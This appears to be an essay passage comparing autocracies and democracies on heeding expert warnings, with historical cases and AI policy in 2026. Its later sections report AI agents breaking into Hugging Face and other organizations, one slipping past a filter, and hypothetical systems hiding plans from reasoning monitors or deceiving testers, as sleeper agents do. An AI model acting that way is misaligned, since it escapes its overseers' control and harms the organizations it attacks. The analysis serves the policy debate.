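A country that shrinks by 2.7 per cent a year for ten years loses about a quarter of its income. Adding 1.4 points to annual growth in every autocratic decade would make the averages equal, but the worst twentieth of those decades would still have shrunk by at least 1.3 per cent a year. Both the lower average and the wider spread therefore contribute to the autocracies' worst decades.

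The raw figures may mislead, because autocracies may have been more common in periods or countries where growth was poor or unstable for other reasons. Knutsen therefore also compares each country with itself over time, allowing for its income and for each year's global events. Under autocracy, the chance that the economy would be shrinking five years later was about 5 percentage points higher, against a normal chance of 34 per cent. The evidence on year-to-year swings in growth is weaker, and it disappears in this kind of comparison when he uses one of his two measures of democracy.

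Other estimates of the spread are larger. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, a blog post by an economist, cites Almeida and Ferreira (2002), who found that the variance of growth was 4.5 times larger in dictatorships. Squaring Knutsen's standard deviations to get variances gives a ratio of only about 2.3. Easterly (2011) accepts that growth varies more among autocracies, but argues that other features that often accompany autocracy could explain this just as well. For example, a poor country that depends on exporting one mineral may be more likely to have a dictator, and its income will be unstable.

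Among autocracies alone, Knutsen found that those whose legislatures could question and investigate the ruler did not grow faster, and may have grown slightly more slowly. This casts some doubt on the idea that any check is better than none. Autocracies with well-organized parties did better. But Stalin and Mao both ruled through well-organized parties, so a party can help run a country without being able to stop its leader.

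### When a leader dies in office

Bad times can bring down a leader, so comparing growth before and after a change of leader can confuse cause and effect. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoid this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths is unlikely to depend on the economy. They exclude assassinations, which may well be connected to conditions in the country. That leaves 57 deaths with good enough data.

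For each death, they compare average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth always changes somewhat from one five-year period to the next, but the variance of these changes was 31 per cent larger than the countries' ordinary fluctuations would produce. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

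The effect came from autocracies, where the figure was 2.1 points. The researchers detected no effect in democracies, but there were so few deaths that they could have missed a modest one. Among autocracies, leaders mattered most in those without political parties or without a legislature. In China, income per person grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao, from the start of the data until his death in 1976, and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards.

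Yet across all 57 deaths, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero. When an autocrat died, growth rose by about 0.4 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Jones and Olken show that growth depends far more on who the ruler is when the ruler is unchecked, but they do not show that unchecked rulers choose worse policies.

Good rulers are also very hard to tell from lucky ones. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimate the effect of each of 650 leaders separately and can distinguish it from zero for only about 45. Autocrats were no more common among those 45 than among the rest. This doesn't contradict Jones and Olken, because Easterly and Pennings also find that the quality of autocrats varies more than that of democratic leaders. But growth in autocracies fluctuates so much for other reasons that the leader's contribution is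 hard to detect. If a country grows 6 percentage points faster than usual under some leader, Easterly and Pennings attribute about 1 point to him, so supporters who cite a strong ruler's growth record are mostly citing luck.

### One man or an institution

Stalin after 1934 and the Soviet leaders of the 1970s were all autocrats, but the later ones had to share decisions with a committee. *The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper by Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), separates personalist autocracies, in which one person or a tiny group holds power, from institutionalized ones, in which a party, an army or a legislature has some say. From 1961 to 2010, democracies grew by 2.4 per cent a year, institutionalized autocracies by 2.31 per cent and personalist ones by 1.37 per cent. A difference of 1 percentage point a year, kept up for fifty years, makes a country 64 per cent richer than it would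 otherwise be.

Blattman and colleagues then adjust for lasting differences between countries and for how each economy was doing before its regime changed. They still find no reliable gap between democracies and institutionalized autocracies. Personalist regimes do worse under only two of the six measures of personal rule. The other four show no penalty, including Polity's rating of limits on the executive, which is probably the closest to the idea of an unchecked ruler.

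Measures of personal rule also match each other only loosely. Some classify parts of Mao's rule as personalist, while others classify the same years as institutionalized. Blattman and colleagues themselves describe the Soviet Union after Stalin as relatively institutionalized, yet Lysenko stayed in favour there for another decade.

They suggest that personal rulers may make worse decisions because frightened or incompetent subordinates tell them too little, but they don't test this directly. They find signs of lower private investment, worse public services and more conflict, any of which could slow growth even under a ruler who listened to experts.

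### Thabo Mbeki and AIDS

Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa in June 1999, after his party, the African National Congress (ANC), won about two-thirds of the vote in a free election. About one in ten South Africans had HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying, and patients who take them in combination can live for decades. Giving one dose of the antiretroviral nevirapine to the mother in labour and another to the newborn nearly halves the baby's risk of infection.

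Mbeki doubted that the virus caused AIDS. In October 1999 he told parliament that AZT, another antiretroviral, was dangerously toxic. The following year he appointed an advisory panel and filled about half of it with people who denied the accepted explanation of AIDS. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors replied with the Durban Declaration, published in *Nature* in July 2000, which called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS conclusive. Mbeki's health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, recommended garlic, beetroot and lemon to people with HIV.

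In 1997, as deputy president, he had already supported the makers of Virodene, an unsound AIDS treatment whose active ingredient was an industrial solvent. The Medicines Control Council, which licensed drugs, refused to let them test it on patients. Lysenko's critics had no regulator that could refuse him in this way. The government replaced the council's chairman in 1998, but the new council refused as well, and Virodene never reached the clinics.

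Mbeki's critics could speak openly, and newspapers, trade unions and eventually Nelson Mandela attacked him. Some public employees were punished for their dissent, including a hospital superintendent who lost his job after letting volunteers give antiretrovirals to rape victims. But nobody went to prison for saying that HIV causes AIDS. Provincial governments also had some freedom to act on their own, and the Western Cape, which the ANC did not control in 1999, began giving drugs to pregnant women before the other provinces did.

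The courts did the most to change the national government's policy. The makers of nevirapine had offered it free for five years, but the health ministry let public hospitals give it to mothers at only two research sites in each province. In 2001 the Treatment Action Campaign, a patients' group, sued and won. The government appealed, and in July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to lift the restriction because the constitution gives people a right to health care. The order covered mothers and babies but not treatment for sick adults. In August 2003 the cabinet agreed to provide that treatment, and clinics began offering it in 2004.

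Chigwedere and colleagues (2008), at Harvard's school of public health, estimate that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, and that 35,000 babies were born with infections that drugs could have prevented. They compare the number of patients treated with the number the government could reasonably have reached. They assume it could have treated half of those in need by 2005, when it treated 23 per cent. That assumption is fairly cautious, since neighbouring Botswana treated about 85 per cent. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist in Cape Town, used the Western Cape as her benchmark instead and estimated 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007.

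Elections did nothing to speed up the change. The ANC won almost 70 per cent of the vote in 2004, with Mbeki still its leader. Most South Africans were not going to let health policy turn them against the party that had ended apartheid, and the people who died were often poor and ashamed of their illness. The party forced Mbeki out in September 2008 over a power struggle that had little to do with AIDS. His successor replaced the health minister the same week.

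### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

Gotabaya Rajapaksa won Sri Lanka's presidency in November 2019 after promising to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In the spring of 2021 he made the change all at once, banning imports of chemical fertilizer and pesticides starting in May. He said farm chemicals were making people ill. The country was also running out of foreign currency, and the ban saved some.

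Urea, the most common nitrogen fertilizer, is 46 per cent nitrogen by weight, while compost contains perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. To replace the nitrogen in 100 kg of urea, a farmer needed between 2.3 and 4.6 tonnes of compost, which also releases nitrogen more slowly. Sri Lanka had far too little compost. Its agricultural economists warned that rice yields would fall by about a quarter and tea yields by a third. The ministry of agriculture dropped one of its best-known critics, the crop scientist Buddhi Marambe, from its committees. In a survey that summer by Verité Research, a think tank in Colombo, most farmers liked the idea of organic farming but wanted more than a year to prepare, and the Soviet specialists of 1929 had also asked for more time.

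The formal checks on Rajapaksa were weak by then. His party and its allies held about two-thirds of the seats in parliament, his brother was prime minister, and parliament had enlarged the president's powers in October 2020. But farmers could still protest, and did so all over the country. Plant inspectors could also still do their jobs. When a ship arrived from China with organic fertilizer, they found harmful bacteria in samples and kept the cargo out, even though the government badly needed it.

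The government lifted the ban in November 2021, less than seven months after it began. That was too late for much of the main rice crop, which farmers had just sown. In 2022 the country harvested about a third less rice than the year before. Fuel shortages and a steep rise in the world price of fertilizer also reduced the harvest. The ban, heavy tax cuts and the loss of tourist income during the pandemic all contributed to the national bankruptcy of April 2022. Crowds drove Rajapaksa from office in July. Nobody has produced a credible count of deaths from the ban.

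### Zero-Covid in China

VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) mentions that people in China have compared the campaign against sparrows with the government's attempt to eliminate Covid-19. It argues that in both cases leaders imposed an extreme policy, resisted expert dissent and got far worse results than they expected. This is a good description of China's Covid policy in 2022, but a poor one of the policy in 2020.

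Local officials in Wuhan first silenced doctors who had noticed a new disease. In January 2020 the government locked down the city, and by April it had almost stopped the virus from spreading in China. Before December 2022 China had reported fewer than 6,000 deaths, while the United States had reported more than 1 million. China probably missed some deaths, but not a catastrophic number. Liu and colleagues (2021) examined death registers and found that slightly fewer people than usual died outside Wuhan in the first three months of 2020. Many epidemiologists at the time supported trying to eliminate the virus, and elected governments in New Zealand and Australia adopted the same policy.

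By 2022 vaccines had made infection much less deadly, and the Omicron variant spread so fast that only constant testing and lockdowns could contain it. Shanghai locked down most of its 25 million people for about two months that spring. Zhang Wenhong, a leading infectious-disease doctor in the city, had suggested in 2021 that the world would have to live with the virus. Online critics called him a traitor, and his university investigated his old doctoral thesis before clearing him. Zhong Nanshan, the government's most famous medical adviser, wrote in April 2022 that China could not pursue its zero-Covid policy indefinitely, and censors removed reports of his article. President Xi Jinping had personally backed the policy and continued to defend it.

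At the end of November 2022, after ten people died in a fire in a locked-down city, crowds in several cities demanded an end to the restrictions, and some called for Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of the rules. It may have had little choice by then, because the virus was already out of control in Beijing and local governments were short of money. But it had not prepared. Only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and the reversal came as winter began.

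Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimate from university obituaries and internet searches that about 1.87 million more people than usual died in the next two months (range 0.7 to 4.4 million), or about 1.3 per thousand people. Covid killed more than 3 per thousand in the United States, so despite its terrible exit, China probably lost a smaller share of its people to the virus.

New Zealand is the better comparison for China's exit from zero-Covid. Its government announced in October 2021 that it would stop trying to eliminate the virus, about seven weeks after the Delta variant got in, and kept many restrictions until about 90 per cent of people over 12 had two doses of vaccine. Its total deaths from 2020 to 2022 were close to normal. New Zealand is small, rich and isolated, so China could not simply have copied it, but China could have vaccinated old people first.

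### Five cases side by side

| Case | Who warned? | Who could object? | How long until reversal? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lysenkoism | Crop specialists and geneticists | Scientists, at growing risk; almost nobody from 1948 to 1953 | 33 years from the vernalization order of 1931 | A generation of Soviet genetics; unknown loss of harvests |
| Great Leap Forward | Biologists on sparrows; Peng Dehuai on waste and false reports | Almost nobody safely after 1957 | About 2 years for sparrows, 3 to 4 for the whole campaign | 16.5 to 45 million deaths, mostly from grain seizures and false reports |
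| AIDS in South Africa | Doctors and scientists worldwide | Press, unions, courts, some provinces | Almost 3 years for mothers, 4 for other patients | About 330,000 deaths |
| Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban | Crop scientists and economists | Farmers, press, some officials | Under 7 months | About a third of the next year's rice, partly for other reasons |
| Zero-Covid | A few senior doctors, cautiously | Almost nobody openly until the protests | About a year after Omicron appeared | Roughly 0.7 to 4.4 million deaths at the exit, after many lives saved earlier |

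Checks did not prevent the initial decision in South Africa or Sri Lanka. We can infer little from these cases about how often checks do prevent one, because selecting cases by their disasters also leaves out the foolish plans that a parliament or regulator stopped. One such plan, Virodene, is remembered only because the man behind it later did so much harm.

Domestic checks did not always shorten the mistake. Mbeki's government resisted treating adults with AIDS for about as long as the Great Leap Forward lasted, while China dropped zero-Covid within days of the protests. How quickly a government changed course seems to have depended at least as much on how visible the harm was and whom it hurt as on checks. Sri Lanka's farmers saw their plants turn yellow within weeks, whereas AIDS patients died years after infection and many of their neighbours never learned why. Lysenkoism, which lasted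 thirty-three years, is the exception. Its critics had lost their laboratories and sometimes their lives, so far fewer people were left to show that the doctrine was wrong.

The best evidence suggests that checks limit the scale of the damage. Death tolls can't prove this, because a famine and an untreated epidemic are too different. Mbeki's policy could kill only people who had HIV or would catch it, while the Leap took food from almost every village. But in South Africa, doctors in the Western Cape treated patients while the national government was still stalling. Their success made it hard for the government to claim that treatment was impractical, and it gave Nattrass a way to estimate how many people had died elsewhere. No Chinese province in 1959 could openly spare its sparrows or keep its grain, which would have shown what happened without the policy.

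## How have political leaders responded to expert warnings about AI?

In September 2026 President Donald Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world a "hoax". President Xi Jinping of China is not known to have said anything like that in public, and in 2025 he told his colleagues that AI carried unprecedented risks. Xi has sounded more careful, although he faces fewer checks on his power. Trump has to deal with courts, Congress, voters and fifty state governments that can pass laws he dislikes. Xi had the legislature abolish presidential term limits in 2018, and no Chinese court, newspaper or election can stop him in practice.

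Two years of evidence from a few leaders is not enough to show that the type of government affects how leaders respond. Trump and Xi also differ in temperament, their countries hold different positions in the AI race, and nobody knows yet which warnings are right.

The people warning about AI also differ from the agronomists of 1929 because some of them run companies that sell it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger. A president who listened to all five would get conflicting advice from people who each had money at stake. But self-interest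 can't explain all the warnings. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI who don't run such companies, have been giving similar ones for years.

### What Trump said and what he signed

Trump opposed regulation from the start of his second term. In January 2025 he ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to AI innovation. In February, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Largely Cheers Trump Hands Off Approach to AI* (2025), Vice President JD Vance rejected global regulation at a summit in Paris and refused to sign a pledge on responsible AI that more than 60 countries signed. China signed it, though the pledge required little of its signatories. Emmanuel Macron, the French president who hosted the summit, also urged Europe to move faster on AI in a December 2026 post reproduced by the Greek news site Enikos, but he argued that people would not adopt it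 widely unless they trusted it.

Warnings about hacking had more effect on Trump. In the spring of 2026 the White House drafted an order to give the government early access to the most powerful new models, partly to protect important computer systems. It invited executives to a signing, then abruptly postponed it. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (in the newsletter binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump's explanation on 21 May that he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead. He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

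The signed order made few changes to the draft, but one was important. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, down from up to 90 in the draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, adds that some people in the industry had wanted 14. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly creates no power to license models. Trump evidently accepted that there was some danger, weighed it against staying ahead of China, and chose a weaker measure.

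Trump treated warnings of an AI takeover differently. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that he opposed a slowdown but was not against some guardrails. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and told AI's critics to "BEWARE!", according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). He also phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and used the call to tell the audience that the robots would not take over.

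Trump also argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. This is partly true, since prosecutors and regulators can pursue a company whose systems break into other people's computers. But they mostly act after harm is done, and humans could not, by definition, reverse an AI takeover.

On 29 September he promised at a public event in Washington that he would "never stifle" the technology. Rugaber's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts this with the alarm among AI executives, several of whom had lunch with him that day. After the lunch he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. In one page they agreed to four layers of oversight:

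- controls during training and deployment, to detect dangerous abilities and stop models from breaking into computer systems;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of the company's board to oversee the team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These are real steps if the companies take them, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the government would depend largely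 on what the companies told it.

Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due within 120 days, by early February 2027. None of the force's four leaders is an AI researcher. The groups Trump listed for it to consult include companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations but not scientists, though some of these groups may employ them.

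### What went ahead without him

A president can direct federal agencies, but he can't repeal a state law by executive order. He needs Congress to override it or a court to strike it down, and Trump has tried both. A December 2025 order sought to stop states from regulating AI in their own ways, and the White House then proposed that Congress override many of their laws. The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

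State governments continued to regulate AI. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a safety bill for large models in 2024 but signed a narrower one in September 2025. It requires the biggest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has set up a process for validating AI auditors. The accord also promises audits, but it is not legally binding on American companies.

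Congress has investigated more than it has legislated. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry in September into how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, asked the committee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican, for an immediate hearing with AI executives. Cruz had said that AI needed "rules and guardrails" but that slowing it down was impossible. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligent AI. In late October Congress was still considering a more moderate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and independent evaluation.

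The most forceful federal action came from Trump's own administration, when Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, opened an investigation of several AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Ferguson has also warned that executives who want regulation may be using safety to obtain rules that keep out smaller competitors.

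Checks can also work against caution. Crowell & Moring report that private plaintiffs have sued AI companies under antitrust law for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. If the plaintiffs win, competitors that agree to slow down for safety may be breaking the law.

Voters may also have influenced what Trump said. Democrats won the November 2026 midterms decisively, and that weekend he told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" and was ready to work with Democrats on safeguards, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He also said he would not accept rules that left the country in "a deep second position" behind China. The election can't be the whole explanation, because he had said he was open to some guardrails in September, the day before he declared himself the only guardrail needed. At a summit in Shenzhen later in November, he opposed "any form of globalist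 regulation" but said of AI that "we have to be careful".

### What Xi has said, and who advises him

Xi made his fullest public statement on AI risk on 25 April 2025, at a Politburo study session on AI. According to the official summary, he said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of danger and respond to emergencies, to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. But much of the summary is about making China self-reliant in chips and software and using AI in industry. That August, the government set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

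The title of Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) suggests that Xi has continued to combine the two themes. On 18 November 2026 he opened the Shenzhen summit, a meeting of Asia-Pacific countries, by calling for closer cooperation on AI. The passage quoted in AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* presents AI as a source of growth and does not mention danger. Xi thus accepts the warnings in principle but weighs them against economic and strategic aims, as Trump does when he talks about hacking.

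Scientists can reach the leadership. At the April 2025 session Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo and made suggestions, somewhat as Qian Sanqiang had briefed Mao on uranium seventy years earlier. In June 2024 Xi wrote a public letter to Andrew Yao, a celebrated computer scientist at Tsinghua University who has co-signed international warnings about losing control of AI. The letter praised Yao's twenty years of teaching and research in China. This is good evidence that Xi respects Yao, but it doesn't show that Xi has asked for his views on the danger.

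China has binding rules on AI, although Trump told CBS that it has no guardrails. Since August 2023 companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have been responsible for what it produces. If a service can influence public opinion, they must also put it through a security assessment and register it with the authorities. Since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some of their custom agents as the date approached.

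Most of these rules govern what AI tells the public, especially about politics, rather than the risk that it might escape its developers' control. A framework that Chinese officials published in September 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance. Still, the Chinese government can already keep a chatbot off the market for political reasons, so it has the means to do so for safety reasons. The American federal government has disclaimed a general power of that kind.

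Nothing public suggests that Xi has a favourite method for making AI safe, as Stalin had a favourite biology.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Official talks on AI between the United States and China lapsed after 2024 and resumed in May 2026. When Xi visited Washington in late September, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue, which would meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Trump was less enthusiastic. Since the United States was ahead, he asked a few days later, "Why would I want to do anything?" (quoted in Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with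 tech executives*).

His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took the dialogue more seriously. Before the Shenzhen summit, he said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him at length. After Trump and Xi met in China, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

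That would be a significant promise, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. In November 2024, the White House did publish a narrower agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target a machine has picked is involved in the decision but may have no real chance to question it.

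In the week of the summit, the United States also tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China, trying to slow down its main rival while discussing shared dangers with it.

### What outsiders cannot see

The official summary of a Politburo study session gives Xi's conclusions but not the expert's warnings or anyone's objections. Outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese scientist has advised Xi to stop a project, or what happened if one did. They also cannot tell whether a Chinese developer has had an accident like OpenAI's and reported it only to the government.

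The sparrow campaign suggests how misleading this silence can be, because readers of Zheng Zuoxin's article on killing the birds could not have known that he had privately advised against exterminating them. A count of only the warnings that leaders are publicly known to have dismissed would include many from the United States and few from China, regardless of what leaders in either country had been told.

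The public record in the United States is also incomplete. In August 2026 officials met the leading companies at the White House to settle how the government would deal with their most powerful models, but the government kept the resulting framework private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy. In September a coalition of groups asked for the framework's release, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress could not write good rules without seeing it. The groups could at least find out that the framework existed and complain publicly that they had not seen it.

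### How the companies reacted to their own failures

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

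Both companies then stopped some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

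In a later incident at OpenAI, an agent in training got past a filter on 20 September and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company, the Press Trust of India reported. Five days later OpenAI said it would pause training its latest models, and on 28 September it halted the release of a new one. Altman told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

These pauses went further than the accord required, and the companies lost time against their competitors by pausing. But the pauses were limited, and the companies themselves decided when to end them. OpenAI began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it resumed its largest training run. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, ten days after its chief executive had called for a slower pace.

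The companies had advantages over any president. They could read the messages their agents had exchanged, their engineers could explain within weeks what had gone wrong, and they had reason to fear lawsuits, investigators and customers. Researchers had also been warning for years that AI systems might evade control. Even so, the summer's pauses came after such systems had broken into real organizations.

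## Would an unchecked ruler be more likely to mishandle warnings about AI?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after accidents, and each company decided for itself when to resume. An unchecked ruler could easily have stopped both companies for years, or ordered them to continue and forbidden anyone to mention the accidents.

The Soviet and Chinese cases suggest how an unchecked ruler might go wrong. Subordinates hide bad results from him. He picks a method that promises quick success and protects it from criticism. Critics fall silent, and nobody inside the country can reverse his decision. This is the main argument that such a ruler would handle warnings about AI worse than a checked government would. But it is based on cases about wheat and grain quotas, and some of its steps fit AI better than others.

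### What a "safe" report is worth

Developers test an AI system before they release it. They may ask it to help with a crime, or leave a password within its reach to see whether the system uses it. If the head of the project has promised the ruler a finished system by a certain date, a tester who finds a serious fault has much the same reason to hide it as a county official had to hide a bad harvest during the Great Leap Forward.

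An example with invented numbers shows how much less reliable a "safe" report would be if the tester kept quiet about some problems. Suppose that 20 per cent of the systems a laboratory builds are unsafe, and that its tests catch 80 per cent of those and never fail a safe one. Of 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe, and the testers find 160 of them. If they report every problem, they pass 840 systems, of which 40 are unsafe, so a system reported as safe has about a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. If they report only half of the problems, they pass 920 systems, of which 120 are unsafe, and the chance rises to 13 per cent. The table also includes a poorer test, which catches 40 per cent of unsafe systems.

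| Per 1,000 systems | Unsafe systems found | Found and reported | Passed as safe | Unsafe among those passed | Risk after a "safe" report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, honest testers | 160 | 160 | 840 | 40 | 5% |
| Good test, half of problems hidden | 160 | 80 | 920 | 120 | 13% |
| Poor test, honest testers | 80 | 80 | 920 | 120 | 13% |
| Poor test, half of problems hidden | 80 | 40 | 960 | 160 | 17% |

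The ruler learns only that a system passed, so he can't tell a good test with frightened testers from a poor test with honest ones. He would need to protect his staff in the first case and improve the science in the second. The risk also grows as he deploys more systems. With ten systems whose faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 39 per cent if testers use the good test and report everything they find, and 75 per cent if they hide half of it. Testers may also hide more when faults are more serious, just as the advisers in Putkaradze's model deceive the ruler more when the country is in trouble.

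If a second team of testers made mistakes and withheld findings independently of the first, it would cut the risk from 13 to about 8 per cent, even with both teams hiding half of what they found. But two teams that fear the same ruler will probably hide the same things.

Some problems are harder to hide with AI than with grain. Computers keep records of each test, and outsiders can rerun it overnight, whereas inspectors have to weigh grain store by store. But a ruler has to know what to check, because an official who wants a system to pass can leave out the test he expects it to fail. Companies in democracies also have a motive to leave out such tests, since they have products to sell, but their employees can tell a newspaper, a regulator or a court with much less fear of prison than an autocrat's officials would have.

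### A safety method with a powerful sponsor

Some AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, which lets engineers look for dangerous plans. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory director penalizes a system during training whenever its written reasoning contains such a plan. In trials on small systems, the share of runs that end in forbidden behaviour falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Like Lysenko's early work on temperature, this is a real result. Other researchers object that a more capable system may learn to leave its plans out of the written reasoning instead of giving them up, and they want five years to find out. The director promises the ruler a safe system in eighteen months, and the ruler puts the director in charge of the national programme.

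From then on the director's standing depends on the method. Whenever a system misbehaves in a test, his staff train it on that test until it passes. The pass rate climbs even if the system has learned only how to pass, much as the "satellite" fields of 1958 gave marvellous yields on the one plot that visitors saw. The director blames the remaining failures on careless engineers or foreign sabotage. A team that designs its own tests loses its computers. Within a year or two the ruler has praised the method in public, so a tester who reported that it didn't work would contradict both the ruler and the director.

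There is no public evidence that any government has such a favourite now. Company executives also stake their reputations on methods, so the danger isn't limited to dictators. But when several companies use different methods and let outsiders evaluate them, the whole country isn't committed to one bad method, and competitors have an interest in pointing out its failures. A ruler who imposed one method on every laboratory would have no others to compare it with, much as China had no comparison when no province could openly spare its sparrows.

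In one respect, an unchecked ruler could silence critics of an AI method more easily than Stalin silenced geneticists. Luk'ianenko went on breeding wheat by genetic methods because he needed little more than seed, land and politically acceptable slogans. Testing a leading AI system requires access to it, and often many expensive chips, so a critic who loses his post can do very little.

Foreign critics are harder to silence, and in a country with free speech even a company's own staff may speak out. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, publicly agreed that the concern was serious. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. A Soviet institute director could not have made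 a comparable statement about the official biology in 1949.

Once critics are quiet, the decision may be impossible to reverse. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical study of how dictatorships decay, models how a calculating ruler reaches this point. Repression removes an immediate threat but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore values his advisers' loyalty more and their competence less, which makes a wrong decision more likely, and subordinates who know better cannot prevent it.

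AI could replace even the subordinates who recognize a ruler's mistakes. Forethought warns that AI systems could develop weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle. If AI also took over safety testing, the ruler would lose the human testers brave enough to report problems, along with those too frightened to do so.

### Why AI is harder to judge than wheat or a bomb

A farmer who sows badly chilled seed sees a thin crop the same summer, and bomb designers know at once whether their bomb has exploded. Some AI failures are nearly as obvious, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But a misaligned system might do excellent work for years if it needed people's trust until it could act without them. A ruler could reasonably take those years of good work as proof of safety, even though a misaligned system could have done the same work as a safe one.

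An AI system may also behave better when engineers test it, whereas wheat grows the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Forethought points to demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. Researchers built these systems deliberately, so the demonstrations show that a system could have a hidden aim, not that systems usually do. If a system did deceive its testers, even honest testers would pass it. People who are free to speak still can't warn about a fault that nobody has found, so a government with checks on its power has less of an advantage here than it had with vernalization, where any honest trial would have shown the problem.

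The worst outcome, an AI takeover, would also be permanent, whereas Mao could call off the killing of sparrows after two years and farmers could go back to normal planting the next spring. This matters because the evidence mostly shows that domestic checks limit, and sometimes shorten, a mistake a leader has already made. Neither South Africa's courts nor Sri Lanka's farmers prevented the first bad decision. Checks would therefore help most if smaller accidents came before a takeover and people were free to publicize them.

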